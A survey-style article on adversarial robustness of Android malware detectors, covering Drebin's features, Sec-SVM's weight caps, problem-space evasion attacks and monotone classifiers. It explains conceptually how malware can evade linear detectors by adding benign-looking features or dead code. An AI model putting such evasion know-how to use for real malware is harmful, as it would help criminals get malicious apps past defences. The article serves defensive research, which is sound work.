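# Hardened Android malware detectors and how they fare against attacks that produce working apps

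## How static Android detectors score an app, and what a realizable attack must achieve

Android malware detection is the task of telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones, preferably before anyone installs them. Android is the world's most widely used mobile operating system, and it accepts apps from third-party markets as well as Google's own store, which makes it easy to spread a malicious app. Antivirus companies find thousands of new samples a day, too many for anyone to write detection rules by hand, so researchers train machine-learning models on large collections of known malware and known harmless ("benign") apps. Many of these models rely on static analysis, which inspects an app's files without running it. Static analysis needs little enough computation to run on a phone, but it misses code that an app downloads or decrypts only once it is running.

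In an evasion attack, an attacker changes the parts of an app that a detector examines but keeps the malicious behaviour intact. This can work even when the detector can see everything in the app. Since 2017, security researchers have proposed a series of hardened detectors meant to withstand such attacks. They test these detectors either by editing the list of numbers that the detector computes from an app, which is easier, or by changing the app itself, which must then still install, run and do its damage. How much either test proves depends on what an app contains and how the detector turns those contents into a score.

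### What Drebin reads in an app

An Android app comes as an APK (Android package), a compressed archive. Two of its files matter most for static detection. The manifest lists the app's screens and background services, the permissions and hardware it needs, and the system events that should start it. The file classes.dex holds the program as bytecode, the compiled form that Android runs. An analyst can recover the app's API calls (requests to the operating system, such as sending a text message) and any web addresses written into the code from the bytecode. The rest of the archive is mostly layouts, pictures and sound.

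*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced the detector that much later work either attacks or tries to strengthen. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) counted 4,995 papers that cite Drebin or Malgenome, another early malware collection, and *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls Drebin's features the field's de facto standard.

Drebin collects eight kinds of strings, four from the manifest and four from the bytecode. The table gives one example of each for an imaginary app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The weights in the last column are also made up.

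| Feature set | Source | Example feature | In the app? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | telephony | 1 | +0.2 |
| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS | 1 | +0.9 |
| App components | manifest | a screen from a popular game library | 0 | −0.7 |
| Filtered intents (events the app listens for) | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED, "the phone has started" | 1 | +0.5 |
| Restricted API calls | bytecode | sendTextMessage() | 1 | +0.4 |
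| Used permissions | bytecode | SEND_SMS | 1 | +0.3 |
| Suspicious API calls | bytecode | getSubscriberId() | 0 | +0.3 |
| Network addresses | bytecode | a popular image host | 0 | −0.8 |

Restricted API calls are those that Android allows only to apps holding a particular permission. A permission counts as used if the app requests it and makes a call that needs it. A restricted call without the matching permission is a clue that the app is malware, because it may be exploiting a flaw to get around Android's protections.

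Across their whole collection Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string has its own position in a vector x, which holds a 1 there if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. How often the string occurs makes no difference. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns one weight per position, by looking for the flat boundary that separates malware from benign apps in the training data with the widest margin. The score of a new app is

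f(x) = w·x + b

where w·x adds up the weights of the strings the app contains and b is a constant, the bias. If f(x) ≥ 0, the verdict is malware. This is the notation of Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, who went on to build Sec-SVM, a hardened variant with capped weights. Arp and colleagues compare the sum with a threshold, which comes to much the same thing.

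With a bias of −1.0, the app in the table has x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, which classifies it as malware by a wide margin. Drebin shows the user the largest terms in the sum as its explanation. On 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples, the original system caught 94% of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of benign apps. However, nobody had tailored those malware samples to evade Drebin.

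### Why attackers prefer to add

Two features in the table have negative weights because, in this made-up example, benign apps tend to have them. Adding both to the malicious app lowers its score from 1.3 to −0.2, so Drebin classifies it as benign even though the part that sends the messages is unchanged.

Removing evidence is worse for the attacker. Deleting the request for SEND_SMS lowers the score by 1.2, because the permission also drops out of "used permissions". The score is then 0.1, so the detector still labels the app as malware, and the app can no longer send messages.

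Demontis and colleagues find that in nearly every feature set, adding features is easier than removing them. Extra permissions and code that never runs don't affect what the app already does. Existing permissions and intent filters have to stay because the app depends on them. An attacker can rename some components, but must also change every reference to them. Encrypting a web address is possible too, but it requires a decryption routine that may itself be a feature. Hiding an API call tends to introduce other calls that look suspicious, and one mistake can break the app, because Android checks an app's integrity during execution and closes it if something is inconsistent.

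This is only a rule of thumb. Some later attacks hide features as well as adding them. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Adding features also has limits. A detector that analyzed only the code an app can reach would ignore dead code, so the attacker would have to change code that runs, where a mistake could break the app.

### A changed vector is not yet an app

The arithmetic above, which altered two entries of x, is an example of a feature-space attack. The attacker, or a researcher simulating one, looks for a change δ that brings f(x + δ) below zero and never builds the app that the new vector would describe. A realizable attack, which most of the literature calls a problem-space attack, looks for an edit to the app itself that gives it a low score once the detector has extracted its features. In *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, Berger, Dvir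 and Hajaj (2022) attribute the frequent neglect of realizable attacks partly to researchers' unfamiliarity with Android.

The hard part is turning the vector back into an app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem, which others shorten to the inverse mapping problem. Feature extraction has no inverse because it discards information, so many apps share the same vector. For example, an app with one call to sendTextMessage() has the same vector as an otherwise identical app with fifty. There are also many vectors that no app can produce. If SEND_SMS in the table were changed to 0 as a requested permission but left at 1 as a used permission, no app could match the vector, since a permission counts as used only if the app requests it.

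This difficulty is milder with images, because an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and adjust the pixels slightly. Drebin's extraction step has no gradient to follow, since a string is either present or absent, so the attacker has to search among possible edits to the app.

Those edits seldom change one feature at a time. An attacker who adds a screen from a game library must also add the code that the screen refers to, which has its own permissions, calls and addresses. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the finished app has the vector x + δ + η instead of the planned x + δ. Suppose the library in the example calls getSubscriberId(). That adds 0.3, the score rises from −0.2 to 0.1, and Drebin flags the app again. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the same addition can have different side effects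 in different apps. Aiming well past the boundary, rather than just past it, therefore leaves an attacker more room for side effects that raise the score.

In one example from Scano and colleagues, copying a single web address from another app also brought in a complete telephony class and an API call that the attack didn't need. Pierazzi and colleagues held that it is generally infeasible to work out an edit's exact effects in advance. Scano and colleagues answer that this is quite practical for Drebin if the edits are small, because an attacker can use simple string matching to see which features each edit will add or hide.

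Feature-space tests still provide some evidence of robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. So if no permitted change to an app's feature vector evades a detector, no real modified app will evade it either, provided the permitted changes cover everything that real edits can produce. But a successful feature-space attack does not prove that a realizable one exists, because there may be no app with the altered vector.

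In practice, feature-space tests often fail the proviso about coverage because they cap the number of features the attacker may alter, as a proxy for effort. One early attack, by Grosse and colleagues, stopped at 20. But one edit to a real app can change dozens of features with no extra effort, so a detector can pass a capped test and still fail against an attacker who has no reason to stay under the cap.

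### Four requirements, two of them in dispute

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four kinds of condition that a realizable attack should define and meet:

- Available transformations: the edits that the attacker can actually make. In their own attack they only add code and never take any away.
- Preserved semantics: the edited app must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so this condition is always relative to some set of tests that both versions pass.
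- Plausibility: a person who inspects the app should take it for a real one.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive routine cleaning before the detector sees the app, for instance by a tool that strips out dead code.

They satisfy most of these requirements by design. The code they add comes from real apps. It never runs, but static tools cannot easily detect this. They also installed and started the edited apps on an emulator as a check, though later authors dispute whether this test is adequate.

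Scano and colleagues accept the first two conditions but do not treat the last two as strict requirements. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector actually does the preprocessing, though people call it trivial. Recognising unreachable code, callbacks and indirect calls by static analysis is difficult and error-prone, so the manipulations that preprocessing should defeat still work.

They argue that fooling a classifier is a different goal from fooling a human analyst, and that a malicious app may need to do only the first. They add that nobody has tested whether human subjects find these apps plausible. They also point out that Pierazzi and colleagues, who set out to avoid obfuscation because it looks suspicious, keep the added code dormant with a technique that is itself a kind of obfuscation.

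The objection about human studies seems right, and "plausible by construction" is a weak claim without them. The argument about preprocessing is less conclusive. Published detectors lack a cleaning step, but a defender can add one after seeing an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that brittle features are usually the first to change when somebody improves a model. They give the example of an attack that only adds manifest entries, which a check for unused permissions could undo. An attack that ignores the last two conditions is therefore full evidence against the detector it was tested on, but somewhat weaker evidence against an app store that also cleans packages and has analysts look at the doubtful ones.

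### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (w and b, in Drebin's case). Demontis and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but assuming it gives an upper bound on the damage and avoids defences that rely on secrecy. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and perhaps the algorithm, and can train a substitute detector, or surrogate, on separately collected data and plan the attack against it.

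A black-box attacker sees only the detector's output, and studies differ in how much that output includes. In the black-box tests by Scano and colleagues, the detector returns its numerical score, and the attacker may query it up to 40 times per app. In those by McFadden and colleagues, the detector returns only the verdict, malware or benign, and the attacker is limited to 20 queries. The difference is substantial, because an attacker who sees the score can tell whether an edit helped even when the verdict stays the same.

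McFadden and colleagues call the edits available to an attacker the capability set, and these matter as much. They complain that earlier papers often introduced a new capability set together with a new way of choosing from it, so it is unclear whether the edits or the selection method produced the results.

### Measures and datasets

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked malware samples, detected before the attack, that the detector then passes as benign |
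| Functional rate | Share of attacked apps that still behave like the original when run |
| False positive rate | Share of benign apps wrongly flagged as malware |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | Share of malware caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign apps are flagged |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision (share of alarms that are right) and recall (share of malware caught) |

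The attack success rate counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so a detector with a higher rate can still stop more malware. Out of 100 malware samples, one detector might catch 60 and lose 30 of them under attack, a success rate of 50%. Another might catch 90 and lose 54, a success rate of 60%, but it still stops 36 samples, compared with 30 for the first. Some studies narrow the count further. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude apps on which their editing software crashed, and McFadden and colleagues attack only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught. Scano and colleagues multiply the success rate by the functional rate to estimate how many apps both evade the detector and still work.

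F1 depends on the proportion of apps that are malicious, because precision does. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 91% if one app in ten is malicious, and about 99% if half are.

Four datasets recur. The labels described here for all but the oldest come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines.

- Drebin, published in 2014, has 123,453 apps from several markets and 5,560 malware samples.
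- APG, the set that Pierazzi and colleagues assembled, has about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 are malware. An app counts as malware if at least four engines flag it and as benign if none does; they discarded everything in between. Scano and colleagues describe their APG data differently, with 89,335 training apps from 2014–2017, 62,302 test apps from 2018 and a threshold of more than four detections. (McFadden and colleagues use "APG" for the attack, not the data.)
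- ELSA has 75,000 training apps from 2017–2019 and 6,250 test apps from 2020–2022. Malware here means more than ten detections, and benign means none.
- Hypercube, in its extended release, has 224,965 apps from 2021–2024, all from Google Play and about 10% of them malware, with two detections enough for the label. *More Is Never Less* (2026) rates it the least biased public dataset for the task.

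The labelling threshold affects the results considerably. When McFadden and colleagues rebuilt Hypercube with a threshold of four detections instead of two, the misclassification rate for malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, presumably because this removed borderline cases. Their attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, which they attribute to better surrogates for the attacker to practise on and a larger pool of detected malware to attack.

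Pierazzi and colleagues split their apps into training and test sets at random, so that they would not mistake the natural evolution of malware for the effect of their attack. ELSA and the later version of APG test on newer apps than they train on. This is closer to real deployment, but the results then reflect both the attack and the evolution of malware.

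## The case for spreading weight over many features

Drebin's score is a sum, so an attacker gains most by changing the features with the largest weights, as the two additions to the made-up SMS app did. Demontis and colleagues observed that an attacker can evade detection with few changes when a few features carry large weights, so they designed Sec-SVM to spread the weight over many features. The attacker then has to change more features and may not be able to do so without breaking the app.

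Earlier work, some of it on spam filters, had recommended more even weights but used rules of thumb to produce them. Demontis and colleagues wanted a training method derived from an explicit measure of vulnerability. They also wanted to keep the classifier linear, because Drebin has to run on a phone and non-linear models take more computation to train.

Forcing an attacker to change more features protects the detector only if many changes are hard to make. Calls added to a working app, for example, have to use registers (the slots in which bytecode holds its working values) that the app does not already need. The attacker also has to know which features to change, and heavy editing tends to leave traces. Demontis and colleagues set aside attacks that encrypt or thoroughly obfuscate the whole program, arguing that these are conspicuous and call for a detector that runs the app. Sec-SVM is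 meant for stealthier attacks that make a limited number of careful changes.

### How much one change can lower the score

Suppose an attacker changes K features, which turns the vector x into x′. The sensitivity of the classifier is the drop in score per changed feature:

Δf = (f(x) − f(x′)) / K = w·(x − x′) / K

The bias b cancels out. Each changed feature goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so it moves the score up or down by exactly its own weight. The total drop therefore cannot exceed the sum of the K largest absolute weights, and the average drop cannot exceed the largest one:

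Δf ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |wⱼ|

Here w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. The quantity on the right is ‖w‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm of w. Lowering it reduces the maximum effect of any single change.

Suppose an app scores +4 under the plain model. An attacker who adds two absent features with weights of −2.5 and −2.0 brings the score to −0.5, and the app passes as benign. If every weight is capped at 0.5 in absolute value and the app still scores +4, eight additions can lower the score only to 0, which still counts as malware because the rule is f(x) ≥ 0. The attacker needs at least nine additions, and may need more if the available features have weights smaller than the cap.

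The assumption that the app still scores +4 matters because halving every weight and the bias would halve the largest weight without changing any classification or the number of changes an attacker needs. Demontis and colleagues address this by rescaling the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. With d features, the largest possible drop in score per change then lies between 1/d, when all the weights are equally large, and 1, when one feature has all the weight. A cap therefore helps only if many moderate weights replace the few heavy ones and the total evidence against a malicious app stays about as strong. If the capped model gave the app in the example a score of only +1.5, four additions could be enough.

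### Training with a cap

An ordinary linear SVM chooses w and b to minimise

½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malware and −1 if it is benign. The sum is the hinge loss. An app adds nothing to it if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and adds more the further it falls short. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two. Sec-SVM minimises the same expression under one extra condition, called a box constraint:

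w_lb ≤ wₖ ≤ w_ub for every feature k

Demontis and colleagues could have added a penalty on ‖w‖∞ instead, with much the same effect. They preferred explicit bounds because these let a designer set different limits for different kinds of feature, depending on how easily an attacker can manipulate them. The problem stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

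Training is gradient descent with a clipping step:

1. Start from random weights inside the box.
2. On a random subset of the training apps, work out the direction in which the objective falls. Only apps that are misclassified or too close to the boundary contribute to the hinge-loss part.
3. Move the weights and the bias a short way in that direction, after trying several step lengths.
4. Reset any weight that has left the box to the nearest bound.
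5. Repeat until the objective barely changes.

Step 4, the projection, clips each weight to its bounds. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, a weight of −0.72 becomes −0.5 and a weight of 0.3 does not change. The published implementation by Biggio and Melis, in *CClassifierSecSVM*, clips the weights this way and lets the user restrict the bounds to selected features. Unlike the published algorithm, it uses all the training apps at every step instead of a subset.

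Once a weight reaches its bound, the procedure can reduce the remaining errors only by giving more weight to other features. As the bounds tighten, more weights end up at one bound or the other.

That leaves the choice of bounds. Demontis and colleagues pick the setting that maximises

A + λS

A is the detection rate at 1% false positives without an attack. S is the average of that rate under simulated white-box attacks that change at most 1, 2, 3 and so on up to M features in each malware sample. Cross-validation on the training data compared upper bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower bounds of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, with λ set to 0.01. Since S cannot exceed 1, the security term is worth at most one percentage point of ordinary detection, so the rule favours a more robust setting only when it is almost as accurate as the alternatives.

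This procedure produced lopsided bounds, which allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a benign app. The tighter lower bound helps because an attacker who only adds features can exploit only the negative weights, and the bound limits how far each addition can reduce the score. With bounds of −0.1 and 0.5, it would take at least 40 additions to bring the app that scored +4 down to zero. Demontis and colleagues found that their simulated attack on Sec-SVM tended to remove features instead of adding them, which is harder to do in a real app.

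With a lower bound of zero on the weights, adding features to an app can't reduce its score. *More Is Never Less* built such a detector, named Drebin+, using Sec-SVM's training procedure with bounds of 0 and 2. None of the additive attacks in that study evaded it, but it also can't count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. Its F1 score on Hypercube, without attacks, was 23.6, compared with 26.9 for Sec-SVM and 30.5 for plain Drebin. If a cap still allows negative weights, an attacker can cancel the evidence of malice by adding features, but has to add more of them.

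### The link to robust optimization

The sensitivity bound shows that small maximum weights are useful, but the ordinary SVM already has a different penalty on the weights. To explain why the penalty should fall on the largest weight, Demontis and colleagues use a theorem from *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008). The theorem concerns robust optimization, which chooses a solution for the worst case within a stated range of disturbances.

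Imagine an adversary who shifts each training sample xᵢ by some amount δᵢ in order to make the hinge loss as large as possible. The sizes of all the shifts together may not exceed c. The robust classifier is the one that does best against this adversary:

min over w, b of max over δ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)), with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c

Xu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training on the undisturbed data with a penalty on the weights:

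min over w, b of c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The term ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the most that a shift of size 1 can change w·x. The proof assumes that no flat boundary separates the training data, so at least one sample is always on the wrong side. The adversary can use the entire budget on that sample and raise its loss by c‖w‖*. Dividing the budget among several samples cannot raise the total loss by more, because each shift raises a sample's loss by at most the size of the shift times ‖w‖*.

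The dual norm depends on how one measures the size of a shift. If size means Euclidean distance, the dual norm is also Euclidean length, which the plain SVM penalises in squared form. The plain SVM is therefore already hardened against noise that changes every feature slightly. An attacker on Drebin's features instead changes a few features completely and leaves the rest as they are. The natural measure is then the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), which for features of 0 and 1 is the number of features changed. Under this measure, the adversary should put the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight, so the penalty becomes c times max |wⱼ|, the quantity Sec-SVM caps.

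The theorem's assumptions only loosely match Android malware. Its adversary has one budget for the whole training set, while a malware author has a separate budget for every app. The theorem also requires symmetric disturbances, in which a feature can move either way equally easily, but real attackers mostly add features. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because allowing every sample to shift at once in the worst direction makes a classifier overly cautious. But malware authors who all add the same popular library would shift every sample in one direction. The theorem is a good reason to prefer a cap on the largest weight to the SVM's usual penalty, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will still detect any particular app after a given number of changes.

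### Security against sparsity

Spreading weight evenly lowers accuracy and also gives up the advantages of a sparse model. Because most of its weights are zero, a sparse model needs less memory and computing time, and its decisions are easier to explain. But an attacker has only a few features to change, so a secure linear model needs many features, including redundant ones.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, studied this conflict on spam and malicious PDF files. They measure evenness as

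E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

which is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. Four weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 give E = 1. Weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the minimum for four features, E = ¼. To get some of both properties, they propose a penalty that mixes the two norms, which they call octagonal after the shape it makes on a graph:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The ‖w‖₁ part drives weights to zero and the ‖w‖∞ part evens out the rest, so a larger ρ buys security with sparsity.

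The spam filter in the tests used 200 words, each present or absent, and the PDF detector used counts of 114 keywords, which the simulated attacker could raise but not lower. On both tasks, the detection rate of the SVM with a pure ‖w‖∞ penalty fell most slowly as the number of changes grew. The octagonal version remained reasonably robust with far fewer non-zero weights. The experiments were small, with 500 training files and 500 test files in each of five repetitions, but the ranking matches the theory's prediction for attacks of this type.

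E does not always predict security. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the ordinary SVM although its weights were less even. Demontis, Russu and colleagues attribute this to E treating all changes alike, while the PDF attacker could only add content. Likewise, if an attacker can only add content to an Android app, a model with large positive weights and tiny negative ones is hard to evade, even if its weights are uneven.

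### The 2017 experiment

Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on a version of the Drebin dataset with 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malware samples. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, using half to train the detector and giving the other half to simulated attackers who had to train a surrogate. The apps not drawn formed the test set.

Drebin extracted more than a million features from these apps. The researchers kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps, and reported that this did not noticeably affect accuracy. The journal version lists 3,777 network addresses, 3,029 suspicious API calls, 2,542 app components and only 152 requested permissions among them. *More Is Never Less* traces the 10,000-feature limit in many later detectors to this experiment.

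The comparison included an earlier method of evening out weights, MCS-SVM (short for multiple classifier system). It trains 50 linear SVMs, each on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features, and averages their outputs. Averaging the outputs of linear models is the same as averaging their weights, so the 50 SVMs reduce to a single linear model that runs as fast as any other. Its weights are more even because any dominant feature is missing from about half of the SVMs, which have to rely on other features.

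Without an attack, MCS-SVM did best, detecting over 96% of malware at 1% false positives. The plain SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind, and a Sec-SVM limited to manifest features did significantly worse. The researchers also ran about 1,500 malware samples from other collections through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code to protect it from copying. This attack altered real app files but was not aimed at Drebin, and every classifier still detected at least 90% of the samples at 1% false positives. DexGuard leaves the manifest almost intact, and most of its techniques do not hide calls to the operating system.

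Sec-SVM is known for its results against targeted attacks. A white-box attacker changed the features with the largest weights first. At 1% false positives, the plain SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this roughly a tenfold improvement, although these figures give a factor of 7.5. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM, 1 in MCS-SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, and Sec-SVM also withstood the attack better than MCS-SVM.

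The cap changed which features the simulated attack modified. Against the plain SVM, the attack most often added getDisplayMessageBody(), a call that reads the text of an SMS. This call occurred in only 2.4% of the malware, and the plain SVM had evidently learned to treat it as strong evidence of a benign app. The probability that the attack would change this feature was about 90% against the plain SVM, 4% against MCS-SVM and less than 0.03% against Sec-SVM. Against Sec-SVM, the attack most often targeted a call that retrieves the name of the phone network, which appeared in 46% of the malware and which the attacker had to remove. When almost all weights are equal, no single change helps the attacker much more than another, so the attack mostly changes features that are common in malware.

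This is strong evidence that spreading weight evenly forces an attacker to change more features, but it doesn't show that the additional changes are hard to make. All the targeted attacks edited feature vectors, and nobody built the apps that the new vectors described. Making fifteen changes instead of two is little extra work if a single edit to the app brings in all fifteen features. *More Is Never Less* tested Sec-SVM using the recorded effects of code transplanted from benign apps, and a white-box attacker evaded the detector every time.

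### What the authors conceded

Demontis and colleagues call their method "clearly not bulletproof" and say its performance may be unsatisfying against attackers who know the system or can train a good surrogate. They suggest retraining often and varying the training data so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. That would help against someone working from an old copy of the detector, but it relies on secrecy, so it does nothing in the white-box case, where the attacker knows the current detector.

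Demontis and colleagues' most serious reservation concerns the mimicry attack, in which the attacker knows the feature set and has a separate collection of apps but does not know the learning algorithm. The attacker adds features that are more common in benign apps than in malware and, where possible, removes features that are more common in malware. For the same number of changes, this is less effective than an attack guided by the detector's own weights. But after many changes, the malware vectors became very similar to those of benign apps, even though the attacker had left every existing manifest feature in place. Demontis and colleagues write that no learning algorithm could then separate the two with satisfactory accuracy. The flaw would be in what Drebin records about an app, which no choice of weights can correct.

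They again answer that so many changes would be difficult to make without damaging the app or leaving traces. The case for Sec-SVM therefore depends entirely on real apps being hard to edit, which the experiment assumed but did not measure.

Demontis and colleagues also assume that every feature is equally easy to manipulate. They defend this as the safer choice because it may be very difficult to tell which features are harder to fake. They suggest that if someone could tell, the training procedure should allow the harder ones larger weights.

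### Evenness in individual decisions

A linear model uses the same weights for all apps, but some apps are still easier to disguise than others. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on Sec-SVM, looked for a sign of this in the explanation of each decision, which lists how much each feature contributed to the score. In a linear model, a feature contributes its weight if the app has the feature and zero if it does not. They hypothesized that an app is harder to disguise when its contributions are spread evenly over many features.

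Researchers trained five classifiers, including a plain linear SVM, Sec-SVM and a non-linear SVM, on the Drebin data and on a newer set of about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. They then used a white-box attack to add features to 1,000 malware samples. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the other classifiers, but the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to evade it.

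One example is a malicious app from the FakeInstaller family, which sends messages to premium-rate numbers. In the non-linear SVM, the ten most important features each contributed between 3.5% and 10.4% of the total. In Sec-SVM, they each contributed between 3.4% and 3.5%, and evading it took 31 additions. For an app from another family, Plankton, contributions were spread about as evenly in one classifier as in the other, and the numbers of additions they withstood were also closer, at 31 for the non-linear SVM and 39 for Sec-SVM. The near-equal contributions in the FakeInstaller example also make Sec-SVM's decision harder to interpret, because an analyst can learn little from them about which feature matters.

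Across apps, evenness correlated with robustness. For one of the two evenness measures, the correlation on the Drebin data ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, depending on the classifier. On the newer data it was weaker for the linear models, from 0.18 for ridge regression to 0.61 for Sec-SVM. The result also depends on the type of explanation. The evenness of the simplest type, which uses only the gradient of the score, did not indicate robustness. In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector, which is the same for every app, and in the non-linear SVM on the newer data the correlation was negative.

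Melis and colleagues suggest that designers could use evenness to choose between detectors without simulating attacks, which can take thousands of steps per app. That seems reasonable as a first screening, but it supports Sec-SVM less than it might appear to, because these attacks also edited vectors and measured the attacker's effort in features. The evenness of a decision's explanation and the number of additions needed to overturn that decision depend on the same weights, so we should expect some correlation between them whether or not the additions are difficult to make in a working app.

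## The case for relying on evidence that is hard to fake

Sec-SVM changes the weights but keeps Drebin's features, so it can't correct a flaw in the features. In the made-up SMS example, the attacker adds a screen from a game library and the address of an image host, which gives the app the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). A harmless game could have the same vector if it uses that library and host, starts a reminder service when the phone starts and texts invitations to the player's friends. Any detector that computes its verdict from the vector alone, whether it is a linear model or a neural network, must treat the two apps alike, so it either misses the malware or raises a false alarm on the game.

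Demontis and colleagues therefore call for features that are harder to manipulate. Han, Mandujano and colleagues (2023) propose four new types of feature for this purpose in *The Android Malware Handbook*, because malware developers often know how analysts examine apps.

The more features a detector records, the less often malware can copy a benign app's feature vector. An attacker who only adds features can do so, in theory, if some benign app has every feature that the malware has. On the Hypercube data, *More Is Never Less* reports that this is true of 32% of malware when the detector uses the usual 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string Drebin extracts. The usual 10,000 cover a median of only 28% of an app's strings, so apps that look identical to the detector often differ in strings that it ignores.

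Recording more is not enough if the extra evidence is also easy to fake. The most accurate detector in that comparison read every string, and a white-box attacker still evaded it 96.5% of the time. An attacker only needs a vector that the detector scores as benign, not an exact copy of a benign one.

### Hard to add, hard to remove

"Hard to fake" can mean three different things:

- **Hard to add.** The attacker can't easily make a malicious app show the feature. Few of Drebin's features qualify.
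- **Hard to remove.** The malware needs whatever produces the feature. This is true of most permissions and intent filters, but not of web addresses.
- **Costly to change without side effects.** Changing the feature also changes others that the detector sees, as hiding an API call can do.

A detector should rely on evidence of malice that is hard to remove and evidence of harmlessness that is hard to add. The side effects of an attacker's changes help the defender only if the detector records them and they raise the app's malware score. For example, DexGuard's string encryption adds a decryption routine to the app, but Drebin doesn't record the routine because it isn't one of the system calls Drebin checks for.

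Demontis and colleagues tested part of this view by training a second Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, to see whether features that an attacker can't remove would limit how closely malware could imitate benign apps. Of the 10,000 features they selected, 8,904 were names of app components and only 243 were requested permissions. An attacker can rename some components, so the set was less secure than one might expect of manifest features.

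Without an attack, this version detected significantly less malware than the full Sec-SVM. It also tended to do worse on samples disguised with DexGuard, although DexGuard leaves the manifest almost intact. Stable features did not make up for the missing evidence from the code. Manifest entries are hard to remove, but an attacker can still imitate benign apps by adding more, as in the mimicry attack. That attack only edited feature vectors, but adding manifest entries is among the easiest changes to make in a real app.

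A test on Windows programs gives the view stronger support. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports, along with signs of tampering such as a removed signature. It compares these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Eight black-box attacks then modified 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, with 60 seconds per attack. In the table, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. "Withstood" is the share of samples that no attack got past the detector.

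| Classifier | EMBER: accuracy | EMBER: withstood | 40 features: accuracy | 40 features: withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a program by its most similar training examples, went from failing completely to withstanding more than nine attacks in ten, with no change to the learning method. The attacks modified real programs, but they were generic and brief, so an attacker who knew the 40 features might do much better. Gimenez and colleagues also chose the features assuming that the attacker lacks the malware's source code, which may be true of a criminal who rents malware but not of the person who wrote it.

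### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Gimenez and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a malware detector entirely from features that attackers can't change, because adding material to a program alters almost all of them. Their alternative is to let the attacker raise features but make sure that this never lowers the score. Two conditions are enough:

1. No edit available to the attacker lowers any feature. If an attacker can turn program P into P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every position, where φ is the feature extraction.
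2. The classifier is monotone, meaning that if x ≤ x′ in every position, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Together, the two conditions give f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a program that the detector flags before the attack stays flagged after any number of edits. The first condition holds for Drebin's features when an attacker only adds to an app, because the features can then only change from 0 to 1. For a linear model, the second condition means that no weight can be negative.

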